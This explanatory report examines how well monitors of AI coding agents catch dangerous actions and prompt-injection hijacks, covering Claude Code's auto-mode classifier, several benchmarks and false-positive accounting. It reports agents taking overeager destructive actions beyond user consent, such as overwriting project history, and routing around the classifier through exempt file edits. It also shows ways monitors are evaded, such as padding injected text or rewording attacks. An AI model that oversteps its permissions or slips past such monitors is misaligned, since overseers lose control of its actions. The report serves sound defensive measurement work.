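The 17% comes from a sample of only 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic attempts is about 4% to 7%. The two don't overlap, so auto mode does seem to be worse at catching overeager actions than synthetic attempts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Sending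 passwords to an unknown server is easier to judge because hardly any request would justify it.

The overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of dangerous actions. Auto mode would miss about 16% of them if nine in ten were overeager and the rest were data theft, but about 7% if those proportions were reversed.

The miss rate on new cases could be higher than 17% because of how Anthropic selected and used the 52 cases. It took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and they may also be harder for a classifier to spot. Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare classifier designs. Neither fact shows how much higher the miss rate might be.

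### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deploying and maintaining software. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves something open, such as which resources the agent may change, how much damage a mistake could do, or how risky the action is. The researchers judged each of the 253 actions in which the agent changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

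One reason is that auto mode exempts file edits inside the project, so the classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%). An agent can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command. When agents had to clean up old files or resources without the usual command-line tool, they tended to edit the files that record the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in these cleanup tasks.

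The exemption explains only part of the result. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 actions it judged. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 142 dangerous actions, of which auto mode missed 115. About 51 of those 115 were file edits, and the classifier allowed the other 64.

The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged, about 80 times the rate that Anthropic found on its employees' tool calls. It blocked a similar share of the dangerous actions, 30%, so on these tasks a block gave almost no information about whether an action was dangerous.

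Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a "fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction", and the details support this explanation. Anthropic had already found that its classifier mostly went wrong when judging what the user had agreed to, and AmPermBench consists entirely of tasks where the user's consent is unclear. If auto mode missed 81% of ambiguous cases and 10% of other dangerous actions, a collection in which one case in ten was ambiguous would give a miss rate of about 17%.

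Neither figure is the miss rate for users in general, because Anthropic's cases come from its own employees and every AmPermBench task is deliberately difficult. Reasonable people could also dispute AmPermBench's labels, which depend on what an underspecified request allows. To apply the results, a company would need to know how often its employees give such requests to an agent that can do damage, and nobody has published a figure for this.

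### What Anthropic added in August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several further tests. In one, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, if Anthropic's employees also approve most dangerous actions, few of those actions would have been in the earlier set of 52.

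Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

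The tests so far give very different miss rates:

| Cases | Number of dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous tasks by Ji and colleagues | About 142 | 81% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | Not stated | 7% |

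Part of the variation may come from changes to the software. By August, for example, the classifier could see whether a project had unsaved work before judging a command that would delete it. This information should make some ambiguous cases easier, but Anthropic reports no new test on tasks like those in AmPermBench. The exemption for file edits remained. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, used a later version of Claude Code and notes that permitted file operations inside the working directory still skip the classifier.

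Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from a company called Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. When the testers turned off all permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so the models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks by themselves. Because the classifier had hardly any attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded, the result doesn't mean that its miss rate is zero.

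The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If the ten repetitions of a scenario always had the same outcome, the upper limit would be about 4%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested a malicious software package as another attack to try.

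The closest thing to a measurement in ordinary use is a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The systems may have flagged the two groups for different reasons, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. The result favours auto mode but doesn't show how many dangerous actions auto mode misses.

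### Detectors that learn the benchmark

The classifier in auto mode is a general language model that follows written instructions. Other detectors learn from labelled examples, and these can fail completely on a new benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, the collection of generated sessions described earlier. They then tested them on the hijacked and harmless runs from AgentDojo. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance:

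| What the detector uses | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained and tested on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Meaning of each step | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

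None of the detectors did better than chance on the new benchmark. The detector based on behaviour and tool counts, for example, flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones. Most of the same designs did well when trained on part of AgentDojo (middle column), so the benchmark isn't impossibly difficult.

The detector that reads the full text shows what went wrong, because it could rely on wording that AgentDrift's generator produced in only some kinds of session. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training but in only about 5% of the hijacked ones. A detector can learn such differences and score almost perfectly without learning anything about hijacking. Removing the digits changed the full-text detector's score by at most 0.001, because many other words give the same kind of clue.

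AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed pieces of attack text appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. The rule would also flag 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed, because it detects whether an attack is present, not whether the agent obeyed it. An attacker could get past it by using different words.

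Holding back part of a benchmark for testing doesn't necessarily reveal this problem. When Abbasi and colleagues removed a field, such as banking or medicine, from the training data, the full-text detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on that field. The same generator produced the text for every field, so the fields shared the same clues.

The experiment can't show which difference between the two benchmarks caused the failure, because they differ in their tools, tasks, attack texts and definitions of a successful attack. One AI model, GPT-4o, also produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. But a company's own sessions would probably also differ from AgentDrift in several of these ways at once.

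Attackers can also control some of the clues that detectors use. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to contain shorter tool outputs than harmless ones, and the detectors used this difference. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text in each hijacked session cut the recall of the detector based on behaviour and tool counts from 77% to 3%, and the detector that uses the order of calls caught none of these sessions. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent, but adding text to a web page or an email is easy.

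### When half the tools are new

Companies add new tools to their agents all the time. By 2025, one public directory listed over 16,800 MCP servers, according to Li and colleagues. To test the effect of new tools separately from other changes, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools in the AgentDrift test sessions, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown.

When every tool was known, the detector that uses the order of calls had the highest AUROC of the three simpler detectors, at 0.936. The detector that combines behaviour with tool counts scored 0.879, and the one that uses only behaviour scored 0.830. When every tool was hidden, the ranking reversed. The call-order detector fell to 0.674 and the combined detector to 0.787, while the behaviour-only detector stayed at 0.830 because it does not use tool names. The ranking changed somewhere between 78% and 48% known tools,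 so if a company replaced about half of its tools, the detector that had scored highest could now score lowest.

False alerts increased even more. At the threshold set during training, the detector that uses the order of calls wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when its training had covered all the tools and 73.7% when it had covered none. In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacks, that is about 44 false alerts in the first case and 722 in the second.

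The detector represents each tool it knows with a set of numbers that it adjusts during training, and it has another set for unknown tools. The training sessions contain no unknown tools, so the detector never learns useful numbers for them. The untrained numbers happen to make harmless sessions look like attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools they hid, and the AUROC with all tools known was no lower than before. With every tool hidden, the AUROC still fell to 0.794, below that of the detector that uses only behaviour. The reversal may also be less common elsewhere. In a similar experiment on AgentDojo, the researchers held back one group of tasks at a time, and the part of the reversal they tested did not appear consistently.

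### A monitor that transfers

AlignmentCheck, the Meta monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, did much better on AgentDojo than the trained detectors. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3, without training it on either benchmark, and it had an AUROC of 0.930. It doesn't read the text that tools return, so it can't rely on the wording of the attacks. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, though, so the score may be slightly too high.

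The monitor ranked runs well, but its alerts still weren't usable. At its standard setting, it flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 9.6%, with more than nine false alerts for each true one.

The researchers then ran the same monitor with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama:

| Benchmark | Language model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision with 2% attacks |
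|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Claude raised less than a quarter as many false alerts as Llama on AgentDojo, but about 40% more on AgentDrift. A Llama 3.3 model had generated the AgentDrift sessions, and Abbasi and colleagues suspect that this familiarity helped Llama. A team that wanted fewer false alerts and tested the monitor on only one of these benchmarks would choose the model that did worse on the other.

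## When does a harmless session that was flagged count as a false positive?

In the false-positive rates compared so far, every flagged harmless session counts as a detector error. But Li and colleagues report that the analysts who review ADR's alerts at Uber labelled 34% of them true positives, 17% "true positives non-malicious" and 49% false positives. Most of the 17% came from Uber's own offensive security teams and penetration testers, who attack the company's systems with its permission.

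The precision of ADR's alerts depends on how that 17% is counted. It is 34% if an alert has to reveal a real incident to count as correct, and 51% if the detector only has to recognise attack behaviour correctly. A team that excluded authorised tests from the calculation would get 34 out of 83, or 41%.

The true positives weren't all attacks either. The most frequent kind was an exposed credential, which can happen without an attacker. The paper doesn't report how much of the 34% came from such leaks, but if they made up 30 points, only 4% of alerts would concern a malicious act. The leaks still deserved an alert, because an exposed credential has to be replaced even if the exposure was accidental. But counting them makes the 34% hard to compare with ADR's precision on ADR-Bench, which has no accidental leaks among its attack techniques.

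The false positives came largely from what Li and colleagues call hard-benign sessions, which have a lot of context, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. They describe many of the false positives as "conservative escalations on complex but benign sessions" rather than errors in the sense of a benchmark label. That is partly fair, since ADR's first tier is instructed to pass on anything unclear. But the second tier is meant to settle unclear cases, and these sessions still reached a person. Li and colleagues also don't give the number of cautious escalations, so readers can't separate them from plain mistakes.

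These percentages are shares of the alerts that analysts labeled, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that are flagged. If ADR examines 10,000 sessions a day and 20 become alerts, about 10 are false positives, or 0.1% of the harmless sessions. If 200 become alerts, about 98 are false positives, or 1%. The percentages from the analysts' labels would be the same in both cases.

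### Why detectors flag harmless sessions

A label with only two values, attack or benign, merges at least five situations:

| Situation | Example | What would prevent the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector error | A password rule matches a random file name | A better rule |
| Authorised testing | A company's own tester plants a prompt injection | A list of who is testing, and when |
| Failed attack | An agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it | Nothing, if the team wants to know about attempts |
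| Risky but permitted act | An old system uses weak encryption that the company has accepted | A recorded exception |
| Escalation for review | An agent reads hundreds of files, some containing keys, to fix a bug | More context for the detector |

Security teams call an alert a benign trigger when its rule correctly matched activity that was authorised or harmless. Authorised tests and permitted risks are benign triggers. Detector errors are not, because the rule matched something it shouldn't have, and neither are failed attacks, because someone was attacking. Escalation describes the detector's uncertainty rather than what the user did, so it can overlap with the other situations.

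Benchmark designers have to label each situation malicious or benign, and an analyst can disagree with their choice. ADR-Bench counts some breaches of company policy as malicious even if the act itself is harmless. Whether an act is a permitted risk or a breach depends on the company's rules, which ADR can look up. Yet when Li and colleagues removed the policy lookup, recall on ADR-Bench hardly changed. They suggest that most attacks in the benchmark violate obvious security properties. If so, the benchmark is a weak test of how well ADR separates permitted risks from forbidden ones.

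### Fourteen million alerts at a supercomputing centre

The most detailed count of these situations comes from ordinary network security, not from AI agents. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (USENIX Security 2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues worked with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre has over 17,000 active users, and the nine members of its security operations centre watch for attacks and respond to them.

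The researchers obtained 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. They then looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards:

| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
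| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | The researchers couldn't determine the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The precision of these alerts is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count as true positives, 27% if attempts count too, and 76% if a correct match is enough. Yang and colleagues define ordinary false positives, where a tool mistakes harmless activity for an attack, but give no separate figure. Any such errors are probably among the unknown alerts, along with unexplained benign triggers and perhaps some attacks the team missed.

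The 1,114 alerts in the smallest category came from only three attacks. In one, an attacker took over a database server and used it to scan other machines, which raised 1,101 alerts. Another was cryptocurrency mining from an internal account, which raised a single alert. The researchers describe the mining as a violation of internal policy, so a stricter definition of "attack" would have excluded it.

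About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside companies that the centre had hired for penetration tests and compliance audits. That is 19% of all alerts. The figure at Uber was 17%, but the systems are so different that the similarity is probably chance. Another 1.4 million arose because the centre hosted websites for partner organisations, which looked like a sign of a compromised machine. About 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed. These aren't really security events, so counting them as correct matches is questionable. Without them, benign triggers would still be at least 31% of alerts.

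Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers write rules to identify benign triggers, one kind of alert at a time. The rules were deliberately cautious, so the true share of benign triggers is probably higher than 48.9%. Some of the activity that looked hostile was the centre's own. The address that appeared to attack on the most days, 573, belonged to a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking system and never documented.

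The blocking system was supposed to act only on clear signs of attack. It handled 6.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts, and about 39% of those 6.5 million were benign triggers. A researcher who labeled everything the system blocked as an attack would therefore have been wrong about two times in five.

Yang and colleagues recommend that datasets distinguish successful attacks from attempts and benign triggers. If a dataset labels attempts and benign triggers as malicious, a detector trained on it will learn to raise more unnecessary alerts. If it labels them as benign, the detector has to learn that a tester's scan is harmless but an intruder's identical scan isn't, which it can't do from the traffic alone.

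The percentages cover only network alerts and come from one research centre whose network is unusually open to outsiders, so applying them to coding agents on company laptops would be a mistake. The categories transfer better, because Uber's analysts also needed a separate label for authorised testing.

### Leaving out the ambiguous sessions

Another way to handle sessions that fit neither label is to leave them out of the score. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, including the requests that programs made to the core of the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. For most of the planted attacks, the researchers specified in advance what traces a success would leave. They then sorted the sessions by what happened:

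| Kind of session | Number | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: no attack planted | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Malicious: attack planted, expected traces found | 1,358 | Attack |
| Dormant: attack planted, but the agent never used the altered tool or content | 1,002 | Harmless |
| Latent: the agent used it, but this kind of attack leaves no trace to find | 66 | Harmless |
| Latent: the agent used it, but the expected traces were missing | 396 | Left out |

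The 396 excluded sessions are about 10% of the collection. Suppose a detector flags half of them, along with 90% of the malicious sessions (its published recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its published false-positive rate). Recall would fall to 81% if the excluded sessions counted as attacks, and the false-positive rate would rise to nearly 12% if they counted as harmless. A company can't exclude ambiguous sessions, because its detector has to either flag each one or let it pass.

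King and colleagues tested part of this effect by recalculating the AUROC with 356 of the 396 sessions counted as attacks, for seven detectors with three selections of evidence each. The AUROC changed little, ranging from a fall of 0.045 to a rise of 0.010. When they also counted the dormant sessions as attacks, it fell by between 0.081 and 0.179. The strongest detector's AUROC went from 0.922 to 0.898 in the first recalculation and to 0.752 in the second.

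The first change is reassuringly small, but the check covers only one direction. Someone looking for completed attacks could reasonably count the excluded sessions as failed attacks, and therefore as harmless, but the researchers don't report that calculation. The exclusions also affect some kinds of attack much more than others. Among attacks that trick an agent into running commands, the researchers excluded 225 sessions and kept 264 as malicious. Across all the other groups in that comparison, they excluded 131 and kept 1,094.

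The dormant sessions make up 44% of the harmless sessions that are scored. A detector that flags a poisoned tool before the agent uses it gets a false positive for each dormant session. This scoring makes sense if the goal is to find sessions where damage occurred, but a security team would probably also want to know about the poisoned tool so it can remove it.

How failed attacks are classified can determine whether a detector looks useful. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance at separating hijacked from harmless AgentDojo runs. When they added the 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless side, the AUROC of the detector that uses behaviour and tool counts rose from 0.473 to 0.626. It rose because the detector happened to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs, not because it had become better at telling hijacked runs from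 ordinary ones.

A simple rule that searches AgentDojo runs for five fixed pieces of attack text flags none of the 392 runs without an attack, so its false-positive rate is 0%. If failed attacks also count as harmless runs, the rate rises to about 88%.

### Which harmless sessions are in the test?

A test set can leave out failed attacks and other ambiguous cases and still give a misleading false-positive rate, because ordinary and hard-benign sessions trigger alerts at different rates. On AgentDrift, the same detector based on behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those that the benchmark's designers had made to resemble attacks. It caught 77.1% of attacks. Putting these rates into the precision formula with a 2% attack rate gives:

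| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| 27% hard (the full test set) | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 24.6 |

The detector, the threshold and the attacks are the same in every row. Moving from the first row to the last lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little unless readers know which harmless sessions were used to calculate it.

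Few companies would have a workload in which 27% of harmless sessions resemble attacks, and few would know their own share. If the share were 5%, this detector's precision would be 10.7%, not far below its precision on ordinary sessions. The harmless sessions that resemble attacks would cause only about 15% of its false alerts, because it also flags many ordinary ones.

Hard sessions matter far more when the detector is accurate. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions are hard, and a detector flags 5% of those but only 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary ones. The hard sessions would then cause about 83% of its false alerts. This may partly explain why complex sessions caused so many of the false positives at Uber. A test with almost no hard sessions could therefore miss most of the false alerts such a detector would raise.

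However, a company cannot infer its own false-alert rate from the AgentDrift results, because a language model wrote the whole benchmark, including the hard sessions, and sessions with real codebases may be hard in other ways. Abbasi and colleagues found that all three of their simpler detectors flagged hard sessions more often than ordinary ones, but the size of that difference at a particular company is unknown until someone measures it.

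### Certain labels or real activity?

When researchers choose test cases for harmless activity, they can look for cases known to be harmless or cases that reflect what people really do. Getting both is hard, because hardly anyone has checked real activity closely enough to be sure it is harmless.

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can recognise malicious Skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts that users install to give an agent new abilities. To be more certain of their labels, the researchers set aside 45,966 of the 48,217 candidates for the harmless set, about 95%. Many of these had only weak evidence of being harmless, such as a scanner finding nothing wrong. The researchers also removed 34 Skills that some sources called malicious and others benign.

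If a Skill counts as harmless because a certain scanner didn't flag it, that scanner can't have any false positives on the test, so a clean scan is a poor basis for the label. But strict selection leaves an unusual sample. Before the final exclusions, 73% of the harmless Skills came from one source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured confidence in the labels over "ecological balance", meaning a realistic mixture.

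The false positive rate can depend heavily on whether the test data comes from the same sources as the training data. One detector learns which words are typical of malicious Skills. When the training and test data came from the same sources, it wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless Skills. On sources not in the training data, it wrongly flagged 340 of 545 harmless Skills (62.4%), while still catching 95.6% of the malicious ones. Giving the classes and sources more equal weight in training reduced the false positive rate on these new sources to 43.3%. The detector had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar style as malicious, so neither 9.4% nor 62.4% would be a good prediction for a company whose Skills follow yet another style.

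*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) takes the other approach. It is a random sample of 4,000 actions from real Claude Code sessions, all run in a mode where the agent acts without asking the user for permission. It is meant for comparing different monitors' false positives on the same actions. Nobody has labelled the actions for harm, although the dataset's name and description present them as benign.

Some of the 4,000 actions may therefore be dangerous. Suppose that 4 of them are, and a monitor blocks those 4 and 8 harmless ones. A researcher who assumes that all the actions are benign would report a false-positive rate of 0.3%, but the true rate is 0.2%. Under the same assumption, a perfect monitor would appear to have a rate of 0.1%. As a monitor becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent false positives may be correct blocks.

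Reducing this error takes little work, because someone only has to examine the 12 blocked actions. Dangerous actions that the monitor allowed would still be mislabelled as harmless, but removing a few actions from a total of 4,000 hardly changes the false-positive rate. Uncertain labels are therefore a smaller problem than an unrealistic sample when measuring false alarms, but they are a serious problem when measuring missed attacks, because the mislabelled actions are the ones the researcher needs to find.

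A sample of real actions can also be unrepresentative. The 4,000 actions came from 61 users, and five people account for 51% of the larger pool from which the actions were sampled. The dataset also leaves out actions from very long sessions, about 2% of the total, because some monitors couldn't process them. In the source data, a monitor blocked 2.2% of the actions over the length limit, compared with 1.2% of those under it. The limit therefore removes some of the long, complex sessions that caused trouble at Uber. The dataset's documentation warns against quoting a block rate measured on it as a false-positive rate for deployed traffic.

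### From actions to sessions

A false positive rate from SWE-BENIGN also has two possible denominators. Claude Code's auto mode would send only 2,110 of the 4,000 actions to its classifier and allow the rest automatically. If the classifier wrongly blocked 20 actions, that would be 0.5% of all actions but 0.9% of those it checked.

Most users notice interruptions per session, not per action. If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly blocks a share p of harmless actions has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one false block in a harmless session with n checked actions. The same formula applies to repeated attack attempts.

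With the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the result is:

| Checked actions in the session | Chance of at least one false block | Average number of false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 28 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 87% | 2 |

An error rate this small would still interrupt one in three harmless sessions of 100 checked actions. The monitor would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 actions to interrupt only 1% of these sessions.

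This calculation should count only checked actions. If the classifier checks 53% of actions, as in SWE-BENIGN, a session with 100 actions has about 53 checked actions, and the chance of a false block falls from 33% to 19%.

False blocks within a session are probably not independent. An agent that runs similar commands throughout a session may get a false block for each of them, while another agent gets none. In 100 sessions with 100 checked actions each, an error rate of 0.4% would produce about 40 false blocks. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 33 sessions. If they came in groups of ten, they would affect only four, though each of those users would be much more annoyed. The rate per action is the same in both cases, so researchers need to count affected sessions directly.

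A test is also less informative than its size suggests when many of its actions come from the same session or user. SWE-BENIGN's 4,000 actions come from 986 sessions, with up to 58 actions from a single session. Its documentation recommends accounting for which actions came from the same user when calculating a margin of error. If one person's unusual habits caused most of the false blocks, another group of 61 users could give a very different result.

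### Is every harmless alert a cost?

There is a good argument for calling every alert on a harmless session a false positive, whatever its cause. An analyst who spends ten minutes investigating a penetration test has less time for real attacks. At the supercomputing centre, about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking, or roughly 1,500 for each member of the team. Whether a rule matched correctly makes little difference to people with that many alerts to review.

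A single category is also harder to manipulate. Developers who evaluate their own detector have an incentive to describe its mistakes as cautious escalations or correct matches on harmless activity. Li and colleagues' comment on Uber's false positives may be accurate, but it makes the 49% look better, and outsiders can't check it.

The main argument for separate classes is that treating all harmless alerts alike can make the detector worse. A penetration tester does what an attacker would do. If Uber's engineers adjusted ADR until it stopped flagging testers' sessions, it would probably also miss real attacks that use the same methods. The 17% is therefore partly evidence that ADR works. Li and colleagues instead suggest considering who the user is and what they are trying to do. That could remove many of these alerts, but an attacker who took over a tester's account might then go unnoticed.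 Giving such alerts a lower priority would be safer than hiding them.

Counting authorised tests separately from false positives is useful even to a team that cares only about analysts' time, because some alerts take much longer to resolve than others. Suppose an analyst can dismiss an authorised test in 2 minutes by checking a list, but needs 20 minutes to understand a session with a large codebase. If all 49 false positives in 100 Uber alerts involved large codebases, they would take over 16 hours to resolve, while the 17 authorised tests would take 34 minutes. A team that knew only that 66 of the 100 alerts were harmless wouldn't know that better handling of complex sessions could save nearly all the time spent on them.

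Sorting the alerts takes work and may not succeed. Yang and colleagues had help from two experienced analysts and still couldn't explain almost a quarter of the alerts. Once analysts with a backlog know that an alert was harmless, they have little reason to record why.

An organisation can reasonably use the broad count to decide how many analysts to hire, and the separate classes to decide what to change in the detector. If it publishes the number of alerts in each class and the number of sessions examined, readers can make either calculation. Uber has published the shares but not the total number of alerts, so readers can calculate only the precision.

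## How can performance in deployment be estimated?

A company that runs a detector can use the number of sessions flagged to estimate how well the detector works on the company's own traffic. Uber has this number for ADR, though readers of the paper don't. A company can also read sessions that the detector didn't flag, or plant attacks itself. These methods need different data and fail in different ways, so combining them is more useful than choosing one.

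### A range instead of one figure

A company that doesn't know its attack prevalence can still calculate results for several possible values. Suppose a detector catches 67% of attacks in a benchmark's mix but only 46% in a mix with more permission abuse, as ADR would in the invented company described earlier. Its developers think the false-positive rate (FPR) lies between 0.1% and 1%. The table gives the number of false alerts for each true one:

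| Attack prevalence | Recall 67%, FPR 0.1% | Recall 46%, FPR 0.1% | Recall 67%, FPR 1% | Recall 46%, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 22 | 149 | 217 |

The change in the mix of attacks multiplies the number by about 1.5, while a tenfold change in prevalence or the false-positive rate multiplies it by about ten. This team would therefore learn more by measuring its false-positive rate than by refining its guess about the mix.

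A range is sometimes enough for a decision. The precision formula implies that:

true alerts per false alert = π / (1 − π) × recall / FPR

Suppose a team will accept up to ten false alerts for each true one. The sequence model that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDrift meets this limit only if more than about 0.7% of sessions contain an attack. Their logistic regression on behaviour and tool counts meets it only above about 2.4%. A company that is confident that fewer than 0.1% of its sessions contain an attack can reject both models without knowing the exact figure.

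One detector can also score higher than another across a range of prevalences. On AgentDrift, Meta's AlignmentCheck, run with Llama 3.3, has a lower weighted average precision than the behaviour-only logistic regression at a prevalence of 1% (0.048 against 0.098), 2% (0.089 against 0.152) and 10% (0.338 against 0.403), although the margins of error overlap at 10%. AlignmentCheck's AUROC, however, is higher (0.856 against 0.830).

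The method fails when the range includes both good and useless results, as it does in the table above. Developers can also choose a range that makes their detector look better. A company can at least use its own data to set an upper limit on prevalence, because the attacks a detector catches can't outnumber the sessions it flags. If the detector flags 1.2% of sessions and catches 67% of attacks, the prevalence is at most 1.2% / 67%, or 1.8%.

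### Correcting the flag rate for errors

That limit assumes that every flagged session is an attack. In reality, the flag rate q, the share of all sessions that the detector flags, includes false alarms:

q = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the prevalence π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

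If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can estimate prevalence from the flag rate without anyone reading sessions. With a flag rate of 1.2%, recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%, the estimated prevalence is 0.3%. If the false-positive rate is 0.8% instead, the estimate is 0.6%, so an error of 0.2 percentage points doubles the estimate. With a false-positive rate of 1.3%, the estimate would be negative, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

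Recall affects the estimate much less. With the false-positive rate at 1.0%, raising recall from 52% to 79%, the range ADR's benchmark result allows, only lowers the estimate from 0.4% to 0.26%.

A company would need a very large test to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to estimate prevalence. If a detector flags 100 of 10,000 harmless sessions, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If it then flags 1.2% of sessions in deployment, the estimated prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.6%. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 percentage points on either side would take about 38,000 harmless sessions. ADR's result on ADR-Bench is consistent with any false-positive rate up to about 1.15%, so the same 1.2% flag rate would be compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.8%.

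A large benchmark doesn't help if the error rates change in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five fields and tested them on the fifth. One detector, which scores the meaning of each step, wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions when its training data covered all the fields, but 4.9% when coding was left out. If a company with no attacks used this detector for coding, it would flag 4.9% of sessions, and the estimator, using the original error rates, would put the prevalence of attacks at 6%. When banking was left out instead, the detector's recall fell from about 80% to 34.5%, which would lower the estimate.

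The flag rate also can't be used to estimate prevalence if the team keeps adjusting the threshold to produce a fixed number of alerts. Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field to restore the original alert rate. It reduced the false-positive rate of the logistic regression on behaviour and tool counts from 50–72% to an average of 22–31%. But the sequence model then caught only 12–27% of attacks, in a calculation that assumed a 2% attack rate.

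A company that reviews its alerts can avoid most of these problems. Suppose a detector flags 3,000 of 300,000 sessions in a month, and analysts find 90 attacks among them. The other 2,910 are false alarms, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.97%. Missed attacks barely change this rate because nearly all sessions are harmless. Even if the detector had missed 3,000 attacks, the rate would be 0.98%.

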